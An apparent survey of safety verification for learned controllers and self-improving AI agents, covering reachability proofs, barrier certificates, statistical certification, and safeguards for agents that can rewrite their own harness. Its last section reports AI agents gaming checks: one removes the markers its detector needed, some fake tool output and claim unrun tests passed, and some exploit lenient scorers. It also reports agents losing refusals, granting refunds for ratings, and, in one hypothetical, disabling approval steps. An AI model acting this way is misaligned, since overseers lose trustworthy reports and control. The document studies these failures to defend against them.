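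Whether a controller can be proved safe depends on how its timing is modeled, as results for a simple pendulum, the smallest system in both sets of tests, show. In the competition, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the pendulum's controller meets the requirement if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The immrax tool, which modeled the controller as responding continuously, found a violation. Akinwande and colleagues also found that the requirement fails when the pendulum's motion is modeled in steps of 0.05 seconds. All three cases used the same network, so proving a controller safe in one model does not guarantee that it is safe when run with different timing.

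*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes reachability analysis as limited to controllers with hundreds of neurons and intractable for motion planners with millions. In its method, the large planner proposes a path and a small, verified controller follows it. Adding state variables also makes the analysis require much more computation. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) aims to reduce this computation by combining forward analysis with backward analysis, which searches for the states that can lead into a given set.

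### Learned barrier certificates

Reachability analysis covers a limited number of steps. A barrier certificate can cover an unlimited number. It is a function h of the state that meets three conditions for a given policy:

1. h ≥ 0 in every permitted starting state.
2. h < 0 in every unsafe state.
3. From any state with h ≥ 0, the policy always leads to another state with h ≥ 0.

The system then starts with h ≥ 0 and can never reach an unsafe state. Earlier sections used a similar function to correct a policy's actions, while this one uses h to prove that the policy needs no correction.

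Engineers can train a second neural network to serve as h, but it may meet the conditions at every training point and violate them between those points. They therefore still have to verify the certificate, which is why Marzari and colleagues write that such methods "shift rather than eliminate" the burden of verification. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to check these conditions with a general-purpose network verifier.

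The usual procedure is to train a certificate, check it and start again if the check fails. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) builds the check into the training by calculating the error over whole regions of states. If the error reaches zero, the certificate is valid and needs no separate check. The policy may still be safe if the error doesn't reach zero. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on most benchmarks, particularly those with many state variables.

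In an evolutionary search, every mutation changes the policy, so the parent's certificate may no longer meet the third condition. A gate could first check whether the parent's certificate still works for the offspring and train a new one only if it doesn't.

### Decision trees in place of networks

Another approach is distillation, which trains a simpler policy, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network. A tree is easier to analyse because it divides the states into boxes and takes a single action in each.

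A proof about a decision tree distilled from a network doesn't automatically apply to the network. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, distilled policies for groups of five to seven drones and checked 18 temporal-logic properties. The trees satisfied 88.9% of them, including all five safety thresholds. Farooq and Iqbal then used tests, not a proof, to check that the safety properties carried over to the original networks. A designer who needs the proof to hold has to deploy the tree. Even for the tree, the result doesn't establish a hard constraint, because one of the thresholds allowed a collision probability of 1% and the measured value was 0.3%.

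*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) tested six tree-based policies that balance a pole on a moving cart. Some imitated neural networks, and the others were trained directly with reinforcement learning. All six scored at least 490 out of 500 points. The reward fully covered the safety constraint, because an episode stopped earning points as soon as the pole fell or the cart left its permitted area. Yet the verifier couldn't prove any of the policies safe for 200 steps, and it could prove one safe for only 27.

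A policy may be safe even if the proof fails, but König and colleagues found real violations for two of the policies. One of these policies failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01% chance of catching a failure, and the policy would easily satisfy a statistical certificate that allows violations in 1% of scenarios.

Greenwood and Song's gate discards unsafe candidates without analyzing why they failed, whereas VESPA uses the failures to train the next policy. When the verifier finds a region that may violate the constraint, the software traces it back ten steps and starts half of the next training episodes from there. The new policy replaces the old one only if the verifier can prove it safe for at least as many steps.

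On the pole-balancing task, this raised the average proven period from 63.8 steps to at least 92.7. The same procedure without the counterexamples reached at least 85.2. With the longer proofs, the average score fell from 496 to 423. On a second task, König and colleagues obtained complete proofs in 53 of 60 runs, but that task required the policy to reach a goal within 200 steps, not to avoid harm.

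The verifier could not prove any pole-balancing policy safe for all 200 steps. In 40 of the 48 runs, it ran out of memory before getting that far. A rule that required proof for all 200 steps would have rejected all of these policies, including any that were safe.

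## Certifying neural policies by random testing

Many neural policies are too large for the exact proofs of the previous section, or run in simulators too complicated for them. A designer can still run the finished policy in many randomly drawn scenarios and aim for a statistical certificate that, with confidence 1 − δ, it violates the constraints in at most a share ε of scenarios. The test needs only a simulator, and the number of scenarios required doesn't depend on the size of the network.

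### How many clean scenarios are enough?

Suppose a policy violates the constraint in a share p of scenarios, and p is greater than ε. The chance that it completes n independent scenarios without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the designer chooses n so that (1 − ε)ⁿ is at most δ, any policy over the limit has less than a δ chance of passing. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

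With ε and δ both at 1%, the right-hand side is 4.605/0.01005, or about 458.2, so the policy must complete 459 scenarios without a violation. Policy B from the section on fitness and selection violates the constraint in 2% of episodes. It had a 67% chance of passing 20 episodes, but its chance of passing 459 is less than 0.01%.

| Permitted share ε | Clean scenarios for 99% confidence | Clean scenarios for 99.9% confidence |
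|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 66 |
| 1% | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 46,050 | 69,075 |

Raising the confidence by making δ ten times smaller requires only 50% more scenarios, while making ε ten times smaller requires about ten times as many.

The formula holds for any policy, but it requires scenarios drawn independently from the distribution specified in the certificate. The designer also has to fix the policy and n before the test. Scenarios that guided the search don't count, because the search selected the policy for doing well in them.

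A certificate can allow violations during testing. If the designer decides beforehand to allow one, 662 scenarios are enough for the same ε and δ. This makes little sense for a hard constraint, because the designer would be accepting a policy after seeing it violate that constraint.

### Testing many candidates

Each test has a chance of up to δ of passing a policy that is over the limit, and these chances add up if a search submits many candidates. Suppose 50 candidates each violate the constraint in just over 1% of scenarios. Each has about a 1% chance of completing 459 scenarios without a violation, so the chance that at least one passes is about 39%.

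The designer can correct for this by dividing δ by the number of tests. The chance of at least one wrong pass is at most the sum of the separate chances, so if each of 50 tests has a 0.02% chance of a wrong pass, the combined chance is at most 1%. The formula then gives ln(0.0002)/ln(0.99), or about 847.5, so each candidate must complete 848 scenarios without a violation. The 50 must include every candidate tested, including those that failed.

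Certifying every candidate in a search of 20,000 still takes up to 29 million scenario runs, because each candidate must pass 1,444 scenarios without a failure. If only the winner is certified, the search can use any tests, and certification takes 459 fresh scenarios. If the winner fails and the next candidate is tested, the correction for multiple tests has to cover both attempts.

A designer who doesn't know how many attempts there will be can give attempt k an error of δ/(k(k + 1)). These errors never add up to more than δ, however long the search continues. The first attempt then needs 528 clean scenarios, the tenth 926 and the fiftieth 1,239.

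The confidence level describes the test and not the policies that pass it. Suppose 990 of 1,000 candidates violate the constraint in just over 1% of scenarios and the other ten never do. With 459 scenarios each, about ten of the 990 pass by luck, along with the ten safe ones, so half of the certified policies are over the limit. (These numbers are an illustration.)

### Using confidence to steer the search

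A certificate issued at the end does nothing to help the search find a policy that will pass. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, put the confidence calculation into the search itself. Their algorithm, Safe Neural Evolutionary Strategies (SNES), takes two requirements: the share of episodes that must satisfy the constraint, p_req, and the confidence in that share, c_req. Each round has four steps:

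1. Make randomly shifted copies of the network, 20 in the experiments, and run each for one episode.
2. Update the number of episodes that satisfied the constraint, s, and the number that violated it, v.
3. Calculate the confidence c that the true share is at least p_req. If every share was equally likely at the start, the counts lead to a Beta(s + 1, v + 1) distribution, and c is the part of it above p_req.
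4. Set λ = max(0, c − c_req)/(1 − c_req). Move the network towards the copies with more reward, weighted by λ, and away from those with higher cost, weighted by 1 − λ.

While the confidence is below the requirement, λ is zero and the search only reduces violations. The table shows values calculated from these formulas for p_req = 85% and c_req = 98%.

| Episodes | Violations | Confidence c | Weight on reward λ |
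|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 96.7% | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 99.9% | 0.94 |
| 40 | 1 | 98.9% | 0.47 |
| 40 | 2 | 95.7% | 0 |

A clean record of 20 episodes is therefore too short for the search to start pursuing reward.

Belzner and Wirsing used these two requirements in a task where an agent follows a randomly moving particle as closely as possible but may collide with it only a limited number of times per episode. During training, the share of episodes that satisfied this constraint settled just above 85%. Episodes that violated it earned more reward, and Belzner and Wirsing note that the policies exploited this in the 15% of episodes where the requirement allowed violations.

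In a second task, an agent crossing a small grid had to avoid a moving obstacle in at least 90% of episodes. The policies easily exceeded this requirement, because an agent that reaches its target quickly has less time to collide. A probabilistic limit therefore leads to deliberate violations only when they improve performance on the task.

The confidence calculated during the search is not a certificate, because the counts include episodes from older versions of the network and every episode comes from a shifted copy of the network. Belzner and Wirsing warn that these estimates need careful interpretation, and they test the fixed network separately.

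Their separate test recalculates c after each episode and stops as soon as it reaches 98%, which gives a bad policy several chances to pass. A policy that satisfies the constraint in just under 85% of episodes can pass as early as episode 24 if it has had no violations, and the chance of that is about 2%. This already equals the permitted error, and every later check adds to it. Fixing the number of episodes in advance avoids the problem.

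### SMC-ES

In July 2026, Curcio and colleagues presented SMC-ES, which leaves no allowance for violations during the search. It combines an evolution strategy with statistical model checking, the name for testing a system on random runs until a statistical guarantee holds. The algorithm works in a loop:

1. Draw random starting states and pick a small, representative set of scenarios.
2. Search for a network that never violates the constraint in this set and whose lowest reward in the set is as high as possible.
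3. Run the network in fresh random scenarios. Record a counterexample whenever it violates the constraint or earns less than a target set slightly below that lowest reward.
4. If there are no counterexamples, return the network with its certificate. Otherwise add them to the set and go back to step 2.

For the cart, the first set might contain no strong outward gusts. If the random test then finds a run of gusts that pushes the cart off the track, every later network has to keep the cart on the track in that scenario before it gets a random test.

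The search in step 2 uses an augmented Lagrangian to combine reward and violations. After each update, it runs the new network on the whole set and keeps the network only if it has no violations and improves the lowest reward. An ordinary evolution strategy can return a network it has never tried, and this check prevents that.

Running every shifted copy on the whole set would take too long, so the algorithm estimates the search direction only from the worst scenarios, those for which no other scenario has both a lower reward and a larger violation. After a failed test, it takes smaller steps and scores each copy by its worst result instead of its average. The loop may never find a network that passes, so it stops when the computing budget runs out.

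### The guarantee and repeated tests

The random test in step 3 comes from *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees* (Esposito, Leva and colleagues, 2025), which used it to design a controller for an industrial system with 1,276 equations. Curcio and colleagues claim that any policy their loop returns has the certificate, but their proof covers only the final call to the test. The loop tests policies until one passes, and after K calls the chance of having certified a policy over the limit can be as high as K times δ. The proof therefore supports the stated confidence only if the first policy passes.

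The published certificates are probably sounder than the proof. Curcio and colleagues write that a policy had to complete "well over 1000" consecutive scenarios, more than twice the minimum of 459. A policy that violates the constraint in more than 1% of scenarios has less than a 0.0044% chance of completing 1,000. If every call required at least that many, up to 231 calls would keep the total error within 1%. A designer using the method can build in the same protection by adding the correction for an unknown number of attempts.

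### What SMC-ES achieved

Curcio and colleagues set ε and δ to 1% and first tried the test on the 25 ready-made reinforcement learning policies mentioned in the first section. Nineteen failed, including all four policies for the humanoid robot. Four of the six that passed were for Hopper, a one-legged robot.

A policy fails the test if it violates the constraint even once, so the result doesn't show that all 19 policies violate it in more than 1% of scenarios. A policy that violates the constraint in one in a thousand scenarios would fail a test of 1,000 scenarios about 63% of the time. But each of the 19 has at least one known violation, which is enough to reject it under a hard constraint.

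SMC-ES found certified policies for all the tasks Curcio and colleagues tried. The next table compares the policies' rewards on four robots with those of the best of ten reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Robot | Certified lower bound, SMC-ES | Best published average | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 11,888 | DACER |
| Ant | 6,505 | 10,133 | TD7 |
| Walker2d | 6,482 | 7,397 | TD7 |
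| Hopper | 3,763 | 4,104 | DACER |

The comparison favours the other algorithms, because their figures are averages over five to ten random seeds near the peak of training, while the SMC-ES figure is a bound that the policy has to reach in at least 99% of scenarios. The SMC-ES bound was still higher than all the averages on the humanoid, but on Ant it was 36% below the best average.

The SMC-ES policies had no violations on the six tasks with a speed limit, which also required the policies to prevent falls in robots that could fall. Certification reduced reward only slightly in the two cases where another algorithm also recorded zero violations. The certified policy's lower bound on reward was 5% below that algorithm's average on the humanoid and 2% below on HalfCheetah.

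In these experiments, only the starting state varied between scenarios. Curcio and colleagues repeated them with random errors of about 1% in the sensor readings and motor commands. They again obtained a certificate for every task, but the guaranteed reward fell by 10% on the humanoid, 27% on Walker2d and 40% on the speed-limited Swimmer. A certificate from the first experiments doesn't cover a robot with noisy sensors, even if the policy and the task are the same.

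The method needs a lot of computation. The humanoid policy took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, equivalent to about 10,900 hours on one, while the reinforcement learning algorithms needed about 5 to 20 hours on a single graphics card. Adding processors brings diminishing returns because they have to exchange the network's parameters. On one task, increasing the number of processors eightfold, from 128 to 1,024, made the search only four times as fast.

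### From the simulator to real robots

A certificate for a simulated robot is useful only if the real robot behaves similarly. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo tested this on a physical cart-pole and quadrotor in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (August 2026). Their method, Curr-ES, starts from a region of starting states in which a simple linear controller is provably safe under a simplified model. It trains and certifies a network there, then enlarges the region along one axis at a time, retraining and retesting after each step. If no network passes, it returns to the last certified network and stops enlarging that axis.

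The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the original for the cart and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. The cart's state has four dimensions and the quadrotor's has twelve, so if these factors are ratios of volume, both correspond to regions about 57% wider along each axis on average.

Enlarging a region also changes what a 1% limit permits. If the quadrotor's region has grown 224-fold in volume, the original region makes up only about 0.45% of it. A policy could crash from every starting state in the original region and still meet the limit for the larger one. Curcio and colleagues checked the original region separately and found no violations there. A designer who cares most about one part of a region needs to check that part separately too, because a certificate for the whole region doesn't guarantee that each part meets the same limit.

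On the physical cart, a network trained with sensor and motor noise settled in 58 to 86 time steps across all tests, while one trained without noise took at least 699. When a powerful fan blew on the quadrotor, the linear controller failed, but both networks completed the course.

Other certified policies did not transfer. Curcio and colleagues also tried the networks from the first stage of training, which had passed the test for the original, smaller region. The first-stage cart network trained without noise failed to balance the pole. Neither of the first-stage quadrotor networks completed its course in a second, more detailed simulator, and one of them crashed. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large certified region is essential for transfer. But the later networks had also trained for longer, so it's unclear whether the larger region or the extra training made the difference.

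In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (October 2026), Cao, Curcio and colleagues applied the method to networks of 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes, small enough for a cheap microcontroller. They tried five network sizes at two control frequencies. In the residual design, the network only adds a correction to the command of a fixed linear controller.

| Training method | Cart policies certified | Quadrotor policies certified |
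|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Evolution strategy, residual design | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Reinforcement learning, residual design | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The residual design with an evolution strategy did best in simulation and was easier to certify than the plain network, so a choice based on certificates would have favored it. On the real quadrotor, however, it crashed at both frequencies, while the plain network completed the course. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to the linear controller, which relies on an approximate model of the aircraft. In the manufacturer's simulator, where the mismatch with that model was small, the residual design had outperformed the plain network.

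Small networks are also less likely to need shrinking after training to fit onto a robot. Cao and colleagues point out that shrinking a network invalidates its certificate, because the smaller network may choose different actions, so engineers have to test the exact version that will run on the robot. The exact proofs described in the previous section may also work for networks this small, provided that engineers have equations for the robot's motion.

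### Does a certified constraint deserve the word "hard"?

The acceptance rule in SMC-ES is hard, because no amount of reward can make up for a recorded violation. However, the rule does not make the constraint hard for the accepted policy, which may still break it in up to 1% of scenarios. Curcio and colleagues therefore claim more than their certificate supports when they write that their policy guarantees the humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state".

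A designer can demand a much smaller ε, but the number of tests then grows with the planned use. Suppose the cart should have at least a 99% chance of completing M trips without a violation, and the designer wants 99% confidence in that claim. Then (1 − ε)^M must be at least 0.99, and the formula for n gives about 458 clean test episodes for every trip. A year at 500 trips a day is 182,500 trips, which requires about 84 million episodes. If the simulator needs a hundredth of a second for each, one processor can run them in about ten days. On the real cart, they would take 458 years. (These numbers are an illustration.)

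Even such a large test doesn't solve the night-shift problem from the first section, where starts near the end of the track are more common in use than in the tests. If no kind of scenario is more than r times as common in use as in the tests, the share of violations in use is at most r times ε. If ε is 1% and those starts are 20 times as common, the certified limit for the night shift rises to 20%. If the tests never include such starts, r is infinite and the certificate gives no limit.

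Simulator errors are harder to allow for, because no such factor describes them. Running 84 million episodes instead of 459 would not have saved the quadrotor with the residual design if the simulated aircraft never behaved like the real one. Physical trials can reveal this mismatch, but few machines can complete even 459 of them for each new version of a policy.

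## When the search can rewrite its own safeguards

In the searches described so far, mutation or learning could change the policy but not the tests that judged it. With language-model agents, the search can sometimes change the tests too. Such an agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that assembles the model's instructions, stores its memory, runs its commands and checks its work. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes systems in which a language model reads the records of an agent's failures and rewrites the harness to fix them. Other systems update the agent's memory or the model's weights. The changes often come from a model rather than from random mutation, but the system still scores them and keeps those that score well.

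Constraints on an agent are usually stored in the parts that the search can modify. An instruction never to delete files without asking is part of the prompt, an approval step is part of the code, and a tendency to refuse harmful requests is part of the weights. A guardrail or permission check built into the agent therefore becomes one more thing that the search can optimise, which Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "optimizer-optimizee collapse" in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*.

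*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent edits a test to accept incomplete output, gives a new tool write access, and then disables the approval step that governed the tool. Each edit could raise the agent's score, because fewer tests fail, more tasks become possible, and the agent no longer waits for approval. Later versions inherit all three edits. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, therefore see the main problem as controlling which changes may persist, not just picking a good candidate.

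### The agent that removed its detector's markers

A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI system that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice and replace them with tests. Their system, the DGM, starts with an archive containing one coding agent and repeats four steps:

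1. Pick a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of being picked.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test runs, propose a new feature and add it to a copy of its own code.
3. Test the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on up to 200 if it does well.
4. Add the new agent to the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

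After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20% for the first agent. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the improvements came from changes to the harness, such as better editing tools and several attempts at a task.

The rule in step 4 is a hard constraint, but it protects the agent's ability to edit code, not its safety. An agent that codes well but behaves dangerously would enter the archive and have a good chance of becoming a parent.

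In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to stop agents from making false claims about using tools. In long conversations, the model sometimes wrote a command and its supposed output as ordinary text without running it. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, although it hadn't run any.

To detect this, the agent's code added markers to the log whenever a tool ran. A checking function then searched the model's own text for these markers. If it found any, the model had imitated a tool's output. Each agent attempted three tasks. On each task, it could earn one point for having no false tool use and, only if it earned that point, a second for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average.

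Over 150 rounds, the search produced Agent 96, which scored 1.67 out of 2.0 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool result from the text if the tool hadn't run. Agent 114 scored the full 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers that the checking function looked for, despite an instruction not to change them. The function then had nothing to detect, although the problem remained unsolved.

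Zhang and colleagues hid the checking function from the agents while the agents modified their code. They found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see the function, though they give no rates. Hiding it wasn't enough to prevent cheating, because the agent's own code still produced the evidence that the function examined. Agent 114 stopped the test from working, unlike the Avida organisms, which evaded a working test by behaving differently in it.

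Two changes to the design would have prevented this. Software outside the agent could run the tools and record each call, so the checker could compare the agent's claims with a record the agent can't edit. The checker could also treat missing evidence as a failure and give the agent a score of zero if a tool ran and left no marker.

The experiment shows that a search can find such a shortcut, but one run can't show how often it will. Three tasks are also too few to establish that an agent never makes false claims.

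### Safety lost without an attacker

A search can also weaken a constraint without touching any detector. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, September 2025) uses the word "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. The paper examines changes to a model's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps that leads to an answer).

To study changes to model weights, Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on self-generated tasks, including Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion. All of them became less safe. In two of the 7-billion-parameter models, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. Another 7-billion-parameter model, which operates a computer, initially refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but it did neither after training on its own failures.

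Saved memories led a coding agent to refuse far fewer requests to write harmful code, even though its weights stayed fixed. The agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and saved summaries of the strategies that worked, which were then added to its prompt. Refusals fell similarly for a workflow using Qwen2.5-72B after 20 rounds of optimisation on ordinary programming problems. The table shows the refusal rates, including those after Shao and colleagues tried a remedy.

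| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals with the remedy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | An instruction to treat memories as references, not rules |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | A safety instruction for the step that combines the answers |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers independently and combined them, preferring the most detailed one. This could remove refusals, making the whole agent less safe even if no component became less safe. If a single attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, and the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do, it refuses 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of requests. This is close to the measured 5.6%, although the calculation assumes that the three attempts are independent, which is unlikely for the same request.

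Shao and colleagues tested agents based on eight models on 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent could create a tool for a harmless purpose in the first task and reuse it in the second, where security mattered. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases, either by using a vulnerable tool or by using a sound one without the necessary checks.

Safety can also drop suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent stored its past conversations and their ratings. Shao and colleagues tested it every ten rounds, and its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Each test had only ten questions, so the measurements are coarse, but an engineer who approved the agent at round 50 would have had no warning.

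All of this happened without anyone tampering with the agents' training or memories. The researchers made harmful requests only to measure the agents' safety. The searches rewarded success at the task and ignored refusals, so the agents could lose safe behaviour just as the cart policies lost the ability to brake on a wet track. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that success in one situation is evidence that an update is useful, but doesn't authorise the agent to reuse it more widely. For example, granting one refund earned a good rating, but that didn't authorise the agent to grant refunds more widely.

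### Anchoring a refusal circuit

If ordinary training erodes refusals, a designer could try to keep the part of the model that produces them from changing. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, used an auxiliary network called a transcoder to split the model's internal activity into many features. They then ran 1,429 harmful prompts through the model and picked out the features that contributed most to refusing. This "safety circuit" made up 1.2% to 1.8% of all features.

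During training, the method penalises any drift of these features from their original activity:

objective = L_evol − λ · L_anchor

L_evol is the task reward, L_anchor measures the drift, and λ weights the penalty. All other features can change freely.

Liu and colleagues trained three small models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with two self-improvement algorithms for 500 steps. They measured safety as the refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that they hadn't used to find the circuit. Under one of the algorithms, without a constraint, the rate fell from 99.0% to 69.9% for Qwen, 98.7% to 75.4% for Gemma and 96.2% to 72.1% for Llama. A reward model that penalised unsafe answers reduced both the decline and the gains in ability. With the circuit penalty, the refusal rate stayed above 95% and the models improved about as much as without any constraint.

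Tests with a larger model and a longer training run gave similar results.

| Model and training length | Safety, unconstrained | Safety, anchored | Ability, unconstrained | Ability, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | 69.85% | 98.47% | 64.72% | 64.58% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | 61.24% | 95.81% | 45.82% | 45.37% |

These are good results for a penalty, but they don't make the constraint hard. If λ is 0.8, a change that raises both the task objective and the drift by 1 still has a net gain of 0.2, so training favours it. At 95.81%, the model complied with about 22 of the 520 harmful requests.

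It's also unclear which value of λ Liu and colleagues used. They give 0.1 for their main comparison, but say elsewhere that they use 0.8 to keep refusals above 95%. When they tested different values on the Llama model, 0.5 gave a refusal rate of only about 90%, so it's hard to see how 0.1 could have achieved more than 95%. Larger values also made the model refuse harmless requests more often. For 0.8, they report only that it refused fewer than 18% of them.

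They also prove that if the drift L_anchor is at most ε, the average refusal probability changes by at most C√ε. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the drift will stay below any particular ε, because the penalty only discourages it. The constant C also grows with the square root of the number of features in the circuit. If there were 1,000 features and the other factors in C came to 1, a drift of 0.01 would give a bound of about 3.2. Since a probability can't change by more than 1, that bound would rule out nothing. (These numbers are an illustration.)

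The proof assumes that refusals depend mainly on the features in the circuit. Liu and colleagues tested this by switching the circuit off, which cut the Llama model's refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no consistent effect. The circuit therefore matters a great deal, but the model still refused almost half of the requests without it, through some mechanism that has no anchor.

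AdvBench also has a narrow scope. It tests only whether a model refuses openly harmful requests, so a model that scores 100% could still grant unjustified refunds and delete the markers that a detector needs.

With this method, the model can't change the penalty during training, because training changes only the weights, while the list of features, the record of their original activity and λ are stored elsewhere. An agent could change the penalty if it could edit its own training script, which Zhang and colleagues suggest as a future extension of the DGM. Even if the penalty can't be changed, training can still trade safety for reward. The projections described earlier don't allow this, because they correct the output whatever the weights are.

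### Keeping the checker outside what the search can change

The practical rule is to store the checker, its inputs and its logs where the search can't write to them, and to recheck every descendant before it runs with any real permissions. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs. Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM's agents in sandboxes with time limits, and they suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate the rest and halt it.

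*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent designed around this separation. The agent may change its genome, which holds its prompts, tools, memory and procedure for improving itself. The scoring programs, hidden tests, spending limits and rules for accepting changes are in a kernel that the agent can't write to. The kernel also records tool calls itself instead of relying on the agent's account, which is the safeguard the DGM experiment lacked.

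Every proposed change to the genome has to pass four checks:

1. It alters at most 12 files, all of them in the genome, and leaves the kernel's files identical to the last byte.
2. The new version's scores on two sets of tasks, one of them held out, fall by no more than 0.03.
3. It costs at most 1.5 times as much to run as the current version.
4. If it improves the score by more than 0.3, a person reviews it before it takes effect.

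The last check is useful because a sudden large improvement may mean the agent has found a flaw in the scoring, as happened when the evolved braking software immediately earned nearly perfect scores.

Small tolerances can add up over many generations. If each version is compared only with the one before, ten accepted changes could lower the score by 0.3, and five could raise the cost by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. These figures are illustrative, not results from the paper. A limit on a safety score would drift in the same way. A hard constraint requires every version to pass the same fixed test with no recorded violations.

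Passing the parent's test isn't always enough, because two updates can look identical to an agent's own checker and still differ in safety. *DoppelVet* (2026) constructs an alternative to each proposed update that gives the checker the same evidence. It runs both from the same starting state and compares what happens before the agent keeps the update. With this method, safety declined at some point in 0.43% of runs over ten generations, down from 30.39%, and no decline remained at the end. Even that rate may be too high if a single violation does lasting damage.

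Engineers sometimes have to change the checker, for instance after finding an error in it. A higher pass rate may then reflect an easier test instead of better agents. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes running the old and new checkers on the same frozen candidates and comparing both with a protected reference. Suppose the old checker accepts 40 of 100 candidates and the new one accepts the same 40 and 15 more. If the reference finds violations in 12 of those 15, the new checker is mostly more lenient, not more accurate. (These numbers are an illustration.)

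When engineers tighten a safety check, they also have to rerun it on the archived agents. In a system like the DGM, any archived agent can become a parent, so one that passed the weaker check could otherwise transmit its fault to new agents long after the check was fixed.

### The price of separation

Rechecking every descendant can take more compute than the search itself. A DGM run of 80 agents on SWE-bench took about two weeks, although no agent attempted more than 200 tasks. By the formula from the previous section, certifying each agent at a violation rate of at most 1%, with 99% confidence across all the tests, would require 895 scenarios without a violation per agent, or 71,600 runs in total. Certifying only the agents that leave the sandbox would take fewer runs, but the others would then have to stay inside it.

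Separation also limits what the search can improve. Zhang and colleagues kept the DGM's archive and its rule for picking parents fixed, and they acknowledge that this may slow the system's progress. In the Infinity Machine, a human operator made the changes that the agent wasn't allowed to make. The operator wrote new sets of search strategies three times, and Ganesan describes manual changes to the harness as decisive for several results. The only playbook update the system wrote for itself and submitted to the gate failed the cost check.

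Write protection prevents a search from tampering with its checker, but the checker can still be wrong. Ganesan reports that agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round, without altering them. In another run, an agent chose the research problem and wrote its own scoring program, which pointed the search in the wrong direction. The kernel tested the program on cases with known answers, a second agent looked for ways to cheat it, and a third checked the final result without seeing the program. None of these checks caught the error. The report covers one researcher's own system over six days, so it can't establish how common such errors are.

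### How far current systems follow the rule

Many current systems protect their tests, but the tests measure something other than safety. In Shah and Kathrotia's comparison of self-improving harnesses, the checks mostly test whether a change improves performance, works on new tasks or saves computation. One system, Self-Harness, accepts a change only if it raises the training score and does not lower the score on a separate set of tasks. If those tasks measured only coding ability, this rule would have accepted the memories that made Shao and colleagues' agent less likely to refuse harmful requests.

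Existing safety checks may not cover how an agent changes itself. Lin and colleagues studied an open-source framework whose security scanner blocked only one of 40 test attacks on the self-modification process. They also divided self-evolving agents into 25 areas by component and stage of development, and judged that 17 had no effective defence, seven had insufficient defences and one had a partial remedy. These ratings are their own and concern deliberate attacks, but accidental changes can enter by the same route.

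The least studied part of the rule is how to handle the descendants of a faulty version once the fault is discovered. Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found that most work on defences concerns which updates to admit, when the agent may use them and how to contain a failure locally. They found little evidence on repairing versions that inherited a fault, or on whether a repair lasts once the agent starts changing again. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, harmful skills that an agent derived from a faulty record can survive after the record is deleted, so engineers need a log of which later changes came from it.
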